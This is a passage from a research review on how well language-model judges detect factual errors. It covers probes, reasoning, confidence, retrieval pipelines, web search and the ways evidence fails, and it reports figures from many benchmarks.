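The sum covers only the middle third of the layers (11 to 22 in Llama). With that range, INTRA's average ROC-AUC for Llama was 77.7%, compared with 65.3% for the first layers, 68.0% for the last ones and 74.4% for layer 16 alone.

The table shows average ROC-AUC over the nine datasets. The last column, calculated from the published scores for each dataset, leaves out PopQA, whose claims about popular and obscure subjects were INTRA's only training data.

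| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average | Average without PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 74.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| INTRA | 77.7% | 72.8% | 69.5% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Written verdict with search | 77.7% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | – | – | – | 84.0% | 83.9% |

INTRA's lead over the written verdict comes entirely from PopQA. On the other eight datasets, the written verdict did slightly better on average, though INTRA still led for Llama. On PopQA, INTRA with Llama reached 89.3%, against 84.7% for GPT-4.1. The test questions used different subjects and templates from the training questions, so INTRA did not simply memorise them. However, Llama had answered both sets of questions, and the probe may have learned what Llama's wrong answers tend to look like. INTRA led in all five popularity groups, so it was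 not relying only on how obscure a subject was.

No probe was best on every model. On Phi-4-mini, two older probes reached 73.3% and 73.1%, well above INTRA, but on Ministral they fell to 58.7% and 53.0%.

The comparison may also understate how well the written verdict performs. The prompt asked for a short explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE. If the scoring used only that final word, the written verdict's ROC-AUC equals its balanced accuracy. INTRA gives a graded score, so its balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off. If its scores for true and false claims followed two bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 73.3% would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 67% at the best cut-off. A user who needs yes-or-no decisions might therefore do better with the written verdict.

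Some of the labels also come from a model. For the dataset of claims from long responses about rare subjects, Llama 3.1 70B checked each claim against supplied evidence. Where it labeled a claim wrongly, a method could lose points for judging the claim correctly. That dataset contains 36,427 of the 52,668 claims, but it counts for a ninth of the average.

INTRA's clearest advantage is speed. With Ministral, it took about 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for the written verdict and 950 with search. Using GPT-4.1 instead of a small model raised the written verdict's ROC-AUC by 12 points, far more than INTRA did. GPT-4.1 probably has more knowledge, but it may also be better at using it.

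### Reasoning and repeated sampling

Reasoning could help a judge recall facts as well as draw conclusions from them. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied recall in *Thinking to Recall*, using models in which reasoning can be switched on or off. Most of their questions were simple and needed a single fact. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this rate for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

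Researchers identified two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall facts. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a test of hard factual questions, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The other is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given the list of earlier kings that it had produced while reasoning.

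Reasoning can also mislead a model, because the model may recall false facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to more mistakes in both the reasoning and the answer, but a difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A judge that recalls a false fact while reasoning could likewise reject a correct claim.

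Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of facts they had not stored. Prompting Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to reason step by step made them more likely to give a correct answer at least once but less consistent. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore help an older or smaller judge less than built-in reasoning helps a newer one. In FELM, chain of thought raised GPT-4's detection rate by only six points, although the prompt left little room to reason.

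Training can improve recall further. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, whereas adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt had raised it only to 61.2%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. The model probably didn't know most of those facts, though the training may also have been a poor match for such questions.

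Repeated sampling is also limited because a model may never generate the correct answer, even when it has the knowledge to recognize it. In *Inside-Out*, the models answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average when they picked the most likely token at each step. A majority vote over 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, and choosing the probe's top-ranked answer raised it to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

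A judge that votes over repeated verdicts faces a similar problem. If it never recalls Keller, another hundred verdicts will not help.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

In the simple model, an ideal judge would rule on the claims whose facts it knows, a share *k* of the total, and say "I don't know" to the rest. To do this, it must recognize when it is guessing, which current models do unreliably. In *Inside-Out*, asking the models to state a probability or a numerical score worked poorly, so Gekhman and colleagues used P(True) instead.

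GPT-6 Sol's results show how little a confidence cut-off can achieve. The model was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions and in 69% of its mistakes. Suppose it makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions. If it declined to judge whenever its confidence was below 90%, it would leave 12 claims undecided and avoid about six mistakes. The other 88 decisions would still contain about 14 mistakes, so its error rate would fall only from 20% to 16%.

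Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions on FACTS Parametric. The benchmark does not test them as judges, but a judge that rarely declines will have to guess when it does not know the answer.

A judge may refuse to give a verdict for reasons other than a gap in its knowledge. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked their small models for verdicts on claims in languages other than English, up to 58% of the responses were refusals or something similar. These refusals probably had more to do with the language than with whether the models knew the facts. A useful test would report the share of claims a judge decides, its error rate on those claims, and its error rate when forced to decide the rest. If the two error rates were equal, "I don't know" would not indicate which claims the judge was more likely to get wrong.

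A judge could also use a probe's score to decide when to decline, but Vazhentsev and colleagues mainly measured how well the methods rank claims, and good ranking doesn't mean that claims with a score of 0.9 are true nine times out of ten. A judge with a false belief is a harder case, because it may be confident and its internal signals may match its verdict.

### How much elicitation can add

Calderon and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit for frontier models. The table applies the simple model to these figures, assuming that the judge uses every fact it recalls in its verdict and has no other evidence.

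| Facts the judge can use | *k* | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled without reasoning | 0.61–0.72 | 81–86% |
| Recalled with or without reasoning | 0.83–0.87 | 92–94% |
| All stored facts | 0.95–0.98 | 98–99% |

By this estimate, reasoning could add about 8 to 11 points of balanced accuracy for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, and perfect recall could add about another 5 or 6. The strict recall test probably makes the first row too low and the gains too large. Judges also fail to use some of the facts they recall. Krumdick and colleagues' judges misgraded some answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves, so there is room to improve *u* as well.

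The limit is much lower for smaller judges. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had stored 77% of the Wikipedia facts, which caps its balanced accuracy at about 88% in the simple model. The 1-billion-parameter version had stored 15%, which caps it at about 57%. On the harder questions in *Inside-Out*, the three models never generated the correct answer for 56% of questions. The probe identified it for only 9% of all questions, leaving about 47% for which neither method found the answer. Some of those facts may still be stored in the weights and retrievable with better elicitation, since the experiment used only one simple probe and did not test reasoning.

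## Giving the judge the missing facts: reference answers, documents and web search

Better prompts and probes can't extract a fact that the judge never stored, so the fact has to come from outside. Developers can supply a reference answer, a document that a person chose, a fixed collection to search, or the open web. Each leaves the judge more work than the one before. If the judge has the reference answer "Mary Kenneth Keller", it only has to notice that Barbara Liskov is someone else. If it has a search engine instead, it has to decide what to look for, find it, and choose between pages that name different women.

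*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge given only the text and the grading criteria relies on its priors when it lacks a critical fact, and may then mark down valid answers that it doesn't know. The paper proposes a judge that gathers evidence before it decides.

### The steps of a checking pipeline

Most systems that check long responses against outside sources split the response into atomic claims, write search queries, retrieve evidence, judge each claim and combine the verdicts. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) is a pipeline of this kind built around Google Search. Given the sentence "Barbara Liskov was the first woman to receive a Ph.D. in computer science, from Stanford University in 1968", it would first split out claims such as that she was the first woman to receive the degree and that she received it from Stanford.

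The splitter should separate the true claim about Liskov's doctorate from the false one that she was the first woman to earn it. If it drops the word "first", only the true claim remains and the error disappears before any search begins. Such losses are fairly common. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that an older system, SAFE, had extracted from chatbot responses. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For instance, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery would have to disappear.

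FacTool then writes two queries for each claim. A query that contains Liskov's name will probably bring up pages that wrongly call her the first. A neutral query is more likely to find Keller, although London's search for the first woman with the degree also turned up many pages naming Liskov. VERIFY, a pipeline in *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reads the results of each search and rewrites the query, for up to five rounds. It could move on from Liskov to women who graduated before 1968, if the model writes such a query.

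Retrieval can miss the decisive passage even when the query is good. FacTool uses the snippets that Google returns. FActScore, a benchmark discussed below, uses five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person in question. For this claim, it would use Liskov's page, but the fact that refutes the claim is about Keller.

At the decision step, the judge may have one page that credits Liskov and another that says Keller graduated in 1965, and it has to recognize that the earlier date settles the question. Judges sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. ChatGPT, working as FacTool's judge, rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, even though its own explanation said that a man in San Francisco had probably created it. Two judges can also reach different verdicts from the same evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two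 that ran the same searches, read the same pages and quoted the same text, but gave it different weight.

The systems also treat missing evidence differently. *FActScore* counts a claim without support as an error, while VERIFY labels it "undecidable". According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, Factcheck-GPT relies on the model's own knowledge when it finds no evidence, so its check of those claims is closed-book again.

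The last step turns the verdicts on single claims into a score for the response. *FActScore* reports the share of claims that the source supports, which is 50% for the Liskov sentence. FacTool calls a response false if any of its claims is false. VERIFY computes a hallucination score,

*H* = (*U* + 0.5 *D*) ÷ √*V*,

where *U* is the number of unsupported claims, *D* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the number of claims that can be checked. The Liskov sentence scores 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71, if the judge finds the false claim unsupported, and 0.35 if it cannot decide. The square root makes the score depend on length. A response with nine false claims out of 18 scores 2.12, although its share of errors is the same.

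Mistakes accumulate along the pipeline. If splitting, querying, retrieval and the decision each succeed independently for 90% of false claims, the pipeline catches about 66% of them.

The simple model from earlier can include evidence with one more number. Let *f* be the share of claims that the judge could not settle alone but can settle with the evidence. Then

*k*′ = *k* + (1 − *k*) *f*,

and balanced accuracy rises by (1 − *k*) *f* ÷ 2. If *f* is 0.4, evidence adds 16 points for a judge with a *k* of 0.2, but only 7 points for one with a *k* of 0.64, the value that GPT-6 Sol's scores implied. Since bad evidence can also talk a judge out of a correct verdict, any *f* calculated from published scores is a net figure.

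### Reference answers and chosen documents

Reference answers raised the agreement of every judge in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. They helped on questions with a single right answer, but Kumar and colleagues found that they did not help on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. Balanced accuracy on the summaries was 55.2% with a correct reference summary and 56.5% without one.

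A long response also contains claims that a reference leaves out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes questions about images, for which people wrote lists of the relevant facts. Its automatic grader compares each response with the list but also has to use common knowledge and the image itself. The grader caught 78% of the contradictions that human annotators had marked and raised false alarms in about 18% of the cases without a contradiction.

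A judge given a chosen document has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. In the three FELM domains that have references, supplying them raised GPT-4's detection rate from 17% to 39% in 2023. The judge doesn't need much text if it gets the right part. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on answers written from supplied documents, using only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall achieved with the full source.

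The comparison also doesn't always need a large model. Kumar and colleagues gave the source to a small entailment model, which only checks whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source.

A judge can still make errors when it has ideal evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets. In a control condition, the judge could search only small stores of evidence selected by the datasets' annotators, and a single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was 81% on FEVER, a set of claims derived from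 Wikipedia, and 74% on FEVER 2.0, a set of claims written to defeat fact-checkers. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, it was 65%, while a judge that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%. The AVeriTeC verdicts include "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence", so these figures are not comparable with yes-or-no accuracy.

### Searching a fixed collection

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with search, for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators divided the biographies into atomic claims and marked each as supported by Wikipedia or not. Labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built automatic judges to replace the annotators.

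Each judge answered "True or False?" for every claim, with or without passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the F1 for finding unsupported claims in biographies written by the three chatbots.

| Judge | InstructGPT's text | ChatGPT's text | PerplexityAI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every claim | 71.4% | 58.3% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA 7B (instruction-tuned), no passages | 61.2% | 52.2% | 31.4% |
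| LLaMA 7B, with passages | 78.7% | 61.9% | 51.1% |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 40.0% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 87.5% | 80.2% | 65.8% |

Without the Wikipedia passages, neither judge clearly beat flagging every claim. Min and colleagues also report the share of claims each judge accepted, and the two sets of figures together allow a rough estimate of the error rates. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT judge missed most unsupported claims without the passages, while the LLaMA judge rejected many supported ones. The passages raised the share of unsupported claims that the ChatGPT judge caught from about 16% to 74%, while its false-alarm rate stayed near 6 or 7%. They cut the LLaMA judge's false-alarm rate from about 44% to 7%, but the share of unsupported claims it caught also fell, from about 57% to 49%.

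That gives an *f* of about 0.63 for ChatGPT and 0.34 for LLaMA, so the larger judge made better use of the same passages. Retrieval was still the main weakness. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that the ChatGPT judge made when given passages, and in 70% of them the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. Some claims can only be refuted by checking a whole page, such as the claim that an actress appeared in a film that her page doesn't list.

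The setting was favourable, because every person had a Wikipedia page and the judge searched only that page. To measure the effect of a larger collection, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages. Accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the judge lost accuracy on those whose correct label was "not enough information". The small stores had contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, so it was easy to abstain. With all of Wikipedia available, the judge probably found passages that looked relevant and based a verdict on them. The drop therefore reflects how easy the small stores had made the test, as well as harder retrieval.

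### Searching the web

Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with a self-check, in which the same model looked for errors using only its own knowledge. The main test used 233 claims from 50 ChatGPT answers to general questions. The table gives counts calculated from the published rates. Its self-check results are for the version without worked examples.

| Judge (2023) | Set-up | False claims caught (of 56) | Correct claims flagged (of 177) | Balanced accuracy |
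|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Self-check | 16 | 17 | 59% |
| ChatGPT | With search | 43 | 47 | 75% |
| GPT-4 | Self-check | 30 | 27 | 69% |
| GPT-4 | With search | 45 | 26 | 83% |

Searching with FacTool gave ChatGPT 27 more detections but also 30 more false alarms, so whether it was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. For GPT-4, search added 15 detections and no false alarms. Chern and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT did better without search because its F1 fell from 84.9% to 81.3% with FacTool, but they counted correct claims as the positive class, which rewards a judge for approving most of the text. If false claims are the positive class, ChatGPT's F1 rises from 36% to 59% with FacTool.

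*f* was 0.39 for ChatGPT and 0.44 for GPT-4. With only 56 false claims, each detection rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference between the two judges means little. Some of the gain came from claims that depended on events after the models' training. For example, GPT-4 with search rejected the claim that Argentina had not won the World Cup since 1986, which was true until December 2022.

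Search helped most with invented citations. Chern and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 short literature reviews, in which 153 of 186 citations were wrong. GPT-4 on its own caught between a quarter and about a third of the wrong ones. With Google Scholar, it caught all 153 and wrongly rejected only 3 of the 33 correct ones. As argued earlier, a judge needs a complete list of papers to reject an invented one, and a scholarly search engine comes close to that.

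SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, sends several Google queries for each claim. On about 16,000 claims, it gave the same label as human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. They reported that it cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

If SAFE were right in 76% of all the disagreements, the human labels would be wrong for about 21% of the claims. That is a high error rate for labels from Min and colleagues' biographies, where pairs of annotators had agreed on 88–96% of the claims. Part of the gap may arise because those annotators asked whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE searched the whole web. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three of them elsewhere.

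### Newer pipelines and search agents

VERIFY and VeriFact each fix a weakness of these older systems. VERIFY sorts the content of a response before checking it, so that it doesn't search for evidence on a question or a disclaimer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested it on 4,467 pieces of content that two people had each judged with Google Search. VERIFY's verdicts correlated more closely with the human ones than the other systems' verdicts did. But all the systems received the pieces that VERIFY had extracted, so the test doesn't measure how well each system splits a response, and it may favour VERIFY.

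VeriFact adds a repair step after splitting. Three language models look for claims that have lost their context and for relations between events that the splitter missed. A single model agreed poorly with the human annotators (an average kappa of 0.33), so Liu, Zhang and colleagues act on a warning from any of the three, which finds 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations. False warnings do little harm because the rewritten claim is usually still correct. The pipeline extracted 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best alternative, and the repair step reduced missing facts by 37%.

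A search agent chooses its own next action. The one Pavlíček and colleagues tested could choose among search methods, read or rerank passages, and search up to six times per claim. With the small stores, it was no more accurate than a single search, though it made 4 to 7 model calls per claim instead of about one. With the full collections, it did not recover the lost accuracy, and it showed no clear gain on 714 further Wikipedia claims. The experiment used one small judge, and its samples could not reveal gains of a few points. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests, 20 verdicts changed.

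Other results also suggest that extra searches and verdicts eventually stop helping. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a single judge got 50 of 100 claims right. A second verdict after a further search was right on the same 50, and a vote over eight verdicts got 48. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a question-answering study in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off.

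How much search adds also depends on the subject. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER. The formula for *k*′ predicts this difference if the judge already knows most of what is in Wikipedia but less about recent politics.

*CaseFacts* (2026) found that a model checking legal claims did worse on all three measures with OpenAI's web search tool than from memory. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, which checks the cited cases against a fixed list of 3,299 and penalises relevant cases outside it. But the accuracy of the verdicts also fell, to 57.4%.

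### Graders with web access at AI laboratories

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader that uses web access to find major and minor factual errors in responses to typical ChatGPT prompts. When people independently assessed claims the grader had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

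This resembles the validation of SAFE in both the level of agreement and the explanation for the disagreements. It has the same weakness, since the grader's developers decided who was right when it disagreed with people. An agreement rate also doesn't show how many errors a grader misses, because a grader that approves every claim will often agree with people when most claims are true. And since people saw only the claims the grader had extracted, they couldn't catch errors lost when it split the text into claims, the kind that Liu, Zhang and colleagues found in SAFE. Separate detection and false-alarm rates, on claims that people extracted themselves, would be more informative.

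### Search or a larger judge?

A developer who is unhappy with a small closed-book judge can give it evidence or replace it with a larger judge. Four experiments allow a comparison of the two options.

| Experiment and measure | Smaller judge alone | Smaller judge with evidence | Larger judge alone | Larger judge with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues: ChatGPT and GPT-4, web search, balanced accuracy | 59% | 75% | 69% | 83% |
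| Min and colleagues: LLaMA 7B and ChatGPT, Wikipedia, estimated balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's text | 57% | 71% | 55% | 83% |
| Krumdick and colleagues: Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o, human answers, kappa | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues: three small models and GPT-4.1, search, ROC-AUC | 72.0% | 77.5% | 84.0% | – |

In the first three rows, the smaller judge with evidence did better than the larger judge without it. Kumar and colleagues found the same for errors judged against a source. Their most capable judge scored an F1 of 21.7% when shown only the answer, while a mid-range judge with the source scored 33.6%. The exception is Vazhentsev and colleagues' comparison, where GPT-4.1 beat the small models even after the small models had searched. GPT-4.1 probably knew many of the facts, while the small models had to interpret whatever the search returned.

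The FACTS suite shows a similar pattern for models that answer questions. GPT-5 mini scored 40 points below GPT-5 on the closed-book questions, but only 10 points below it on the search test, where models can use a search tool (68% against 78%). The two tests use different questions, so the figures do not measure how much search helped either model.

Giving a small judge web search can cost more than using a larger judge without it. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' sample, SAFE extracted about 25 claims per response. At FacTool's rate of two queries per claim, checking them would take about 50 searches, and VERIFY's five rounds could raise that to 125. If each claim also needs one model call to write the queries and one to decide, the small model runs about 50 times per response, while a larger judge can read the whole response in one call. The judges that Kumar and colleagues compared differed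 in price by a factor of 10 to 17, so one call to an expensive judge could cost less than 50 calls to a cheap one, depending on how much text each call processes. Checking several claims in one call would narrow the difference. Search also nearly quadrupled the time per claim in Vazhentsev and colleagues' test.

A system could run fewer searches by looking up only the claims that the judge cannot settle alone. For a judge with a *k* of 0.64, that would be about nine of the 25 claims. But the judge has to recognise which nine they are. GPT-6 Sol was highly confident in most of its mistakes, so searching only when the judge's confidence was low would leave most of those mistakes unchecked.

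## Why evidence does not remove every error

With evidence, the judges in the FacTool and FActScore experiments settled between a third and two thirds of the claims they could not settle alone. The rest stayed wrong for several reasons. A search can miss the decisive passage, or return one that is false or out of date. Some claims are too vague to check. A judge can also be given the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict, sometimes because it relies on its prior knowledge instead.

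### Where the errors arise

To tell a failed search from a failed judgement, researchers have to record what the judge read as well as what it decided. Pavlíček and colleagues did this for their 293 claims. With the small stores of selected evidence, a single search followed by one verdict produced 78 errors, including five runs that broke down. In 34 cases, the final answer was "not enough information" although the annotators had marked the claim as supported or refuted. The judge had received the complete evidence in 33 of those 34.

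The judge abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but automatic rules replaced it. One rule accepts "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but the judge entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage met the rule's requirement, the rules changed the answer to "not enough information". On the real-world claims of AVeriTeC, these safeguards lowered accuracy by six points.

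*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer review, categorized 150 errors made by five judges that could search the paper under review. In more than half, the judge had the right passage but did not label the claim supported because the passage omitted a small detail in the claim, such as an exact count.

| Study | Errors examined | Decisive evidence missing | Evidence present, judge abstained or was too strict | Other |
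|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, Wikipedia passages | 30 | 70% | – | 30% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, small stores | 34 wrong abstentions | 3% | 44% | 53% (rules changed the verdict) |
| *Peerify*, passages from one paper | 150 | 36% | 55% | 9% (unreadable output) |

The shares differ so much because some searches were harder than others. Pavlíček and colleagues first made theirs almost trivial, to make errors in later steps easier to see. When they switched to archived web pages, many of the annotators' sources were missing from the collection. Of 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotations cite web pages, 39 had every cited page in the collection and 33 had none. Other pages may have settled some of those 33 claims, but no search of the collection could have found the pages the annotators cited.

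### Partly wrong answers

A judge can also notice that an answer is wrong but misjudge how wrong it is. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset and had a language model worsen each reference answer in four steps. In a passage about US Independence Day, the first step moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the second moves it to 1781. The third turns the federal holiday into an unofficial event, and the fourth changes the colonies' former ruler to Spain. Six open-weight judges then scored all 500 versions, given the correct answer for reference.

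If scores fell by the same amount at every step, the correlation between step and score would be −1. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.74 for the six judges, and from −0.82 to −0.87 for pipelines that split the answer and the reference into claims and compare them. The judges and pipelines mostly used different models, but Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the sentences and a small entailment model compared them. Size mattered little among the judges, since the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 also reached −0.74.

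The test favours pipelines that count facts, because the steps were meant to spread the changes about evenly. Some items are also easy. For example, after the first change, the Independence Day passage still calls the holiday the Fourth of July, so a judge could spot that error without a reference. Two people compared the machine-made errors with an expert's for 20 questions and mostly rated them equally good, but the two raters agreed little more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.11). The experiments date from 2025 and include no frontier model as a judge, so they are weak evidence of how well current frontier models grade.

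### Claims that no source can settle

*R2VC* (2026), a paper on a modular fact-checker, proposes error types that include claims with a missing referent or date, claims that cannot be verified from the collection, and sources that disagree. The question about the first woman with a doctorate in computer science is similarly unclear about the country and the official name of the degree, so a judge with perfect search would still have to guess what the user meant.

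When sources conflict, the right verdict may be that they conflict, but judges seldom give it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges often gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence even though their instructions allowed them to report the conflict. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on the claims labelled as having too little evidence or conflicting evidence.

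Binary benchmarks such as FELM do not show this failure, because a judge that guesses on an unclear claim looks the same as one that has found an answer.

### False and outdated evidence

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how evidence affects a judge's existing verdicts. Without providing evidence, they asked seven models for repeated verdicts on political, numerical and other public claims, and counted a model as confident on a claim if all its verdicts were the same. They then gave models accurate evidence on claims they had confidently judged wrong, and evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false on claims they had confidently judged right. The table shows five of the models.

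| Judge | Correct without evidence | Confident correct verdicts kept despite false evidence | Confident wrong verdicts corrected by accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

Accurate evidence corrected fewer than half of the confident mistakes, and false evidence overturned most of the confident correct verdicts of the two weakest models in the table. Sun and colleagues also found that models incorporated news about events after their training more readily than they corrected confident mistakes.

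These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable evidence has to be before it helps. Let *L* be the share of all claims on which false evidence turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and *G* the share on which accurate evidence turns a wrong verdict into a right one. If evidence has no other effects, it raises accuracy only when the share of evidence that is accurate exceeds

*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

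For DeepSeek-v3, *L* is 19% and *G* about 16%, so evidence helps once 55% of it is accurate. The threshold is about 80% for GPT-4o mini and above 90% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen was right most often without evidence, so bad evidence could hurt it most and good evidence could help it least. These thresholds may be too high, because real errors in web pages are probably less blatant than deliberate alterations. Qwen's lead may also reflect its default verdict more than its knowledge. Mistral 7B got only 14.7% of these two-way verdicts right, which suggests that true and false claims were not evenly mixed.

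### Records with gaps

Evidence can also mislead by omission. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered RFCs (Requests for Comments). The RFC index records which document replaced which. RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, a document about mobile networks, within a month, so an answer that cites RFC 6312 as current is wrong even if it quotes the title correctly.

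For 48 such replacements, four judges saw the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement. In most conditions the judge also saw one line from a record giving the cited document's status. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a lookup program with no language model would have caught all 48.

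Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The lookup catches none of those 24. The table shows how many the judges caught.

| Judge | No record, texts only | Incomplete record | Same record, headed as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
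| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they passed most of the answers they missed without comment. Shah and colleagues saw the same drop when they deleted a different random half of the record. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, barely helped. With that wording, Gemini caught 6 of the 24, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none.

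The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers that cited a document a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these from the texts alone, none with the incomplete record, and eight again with the warning. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record, when it would have been better to weigh it against the texts for each document. With only 24 items per condition, small differences between judges mean little.

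Shah and colleagues also ran seven judges on replaced clauses in India's rooftop-solar rules. An AI system had drafted the answer key, and the people who reviewed it reached a different outcome in 18 of 60 cases, so the results are only descriptive.

### Judges that overrule the reference

Although judges relied on an incomplete record, they often resist a reference answer that contradicts what they know. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. NQ-Open contains questions typed into Google, SciQ covers school science, PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. The experimenters replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and told the judge to grade against it. In a *random swap*, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, "Bing Russell" replaced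 "Shere Khan" as the answer to who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer.

The judge then graded two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the wrong reference. A judge that follows instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference it is given. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the judges lost when the reference changed.

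| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
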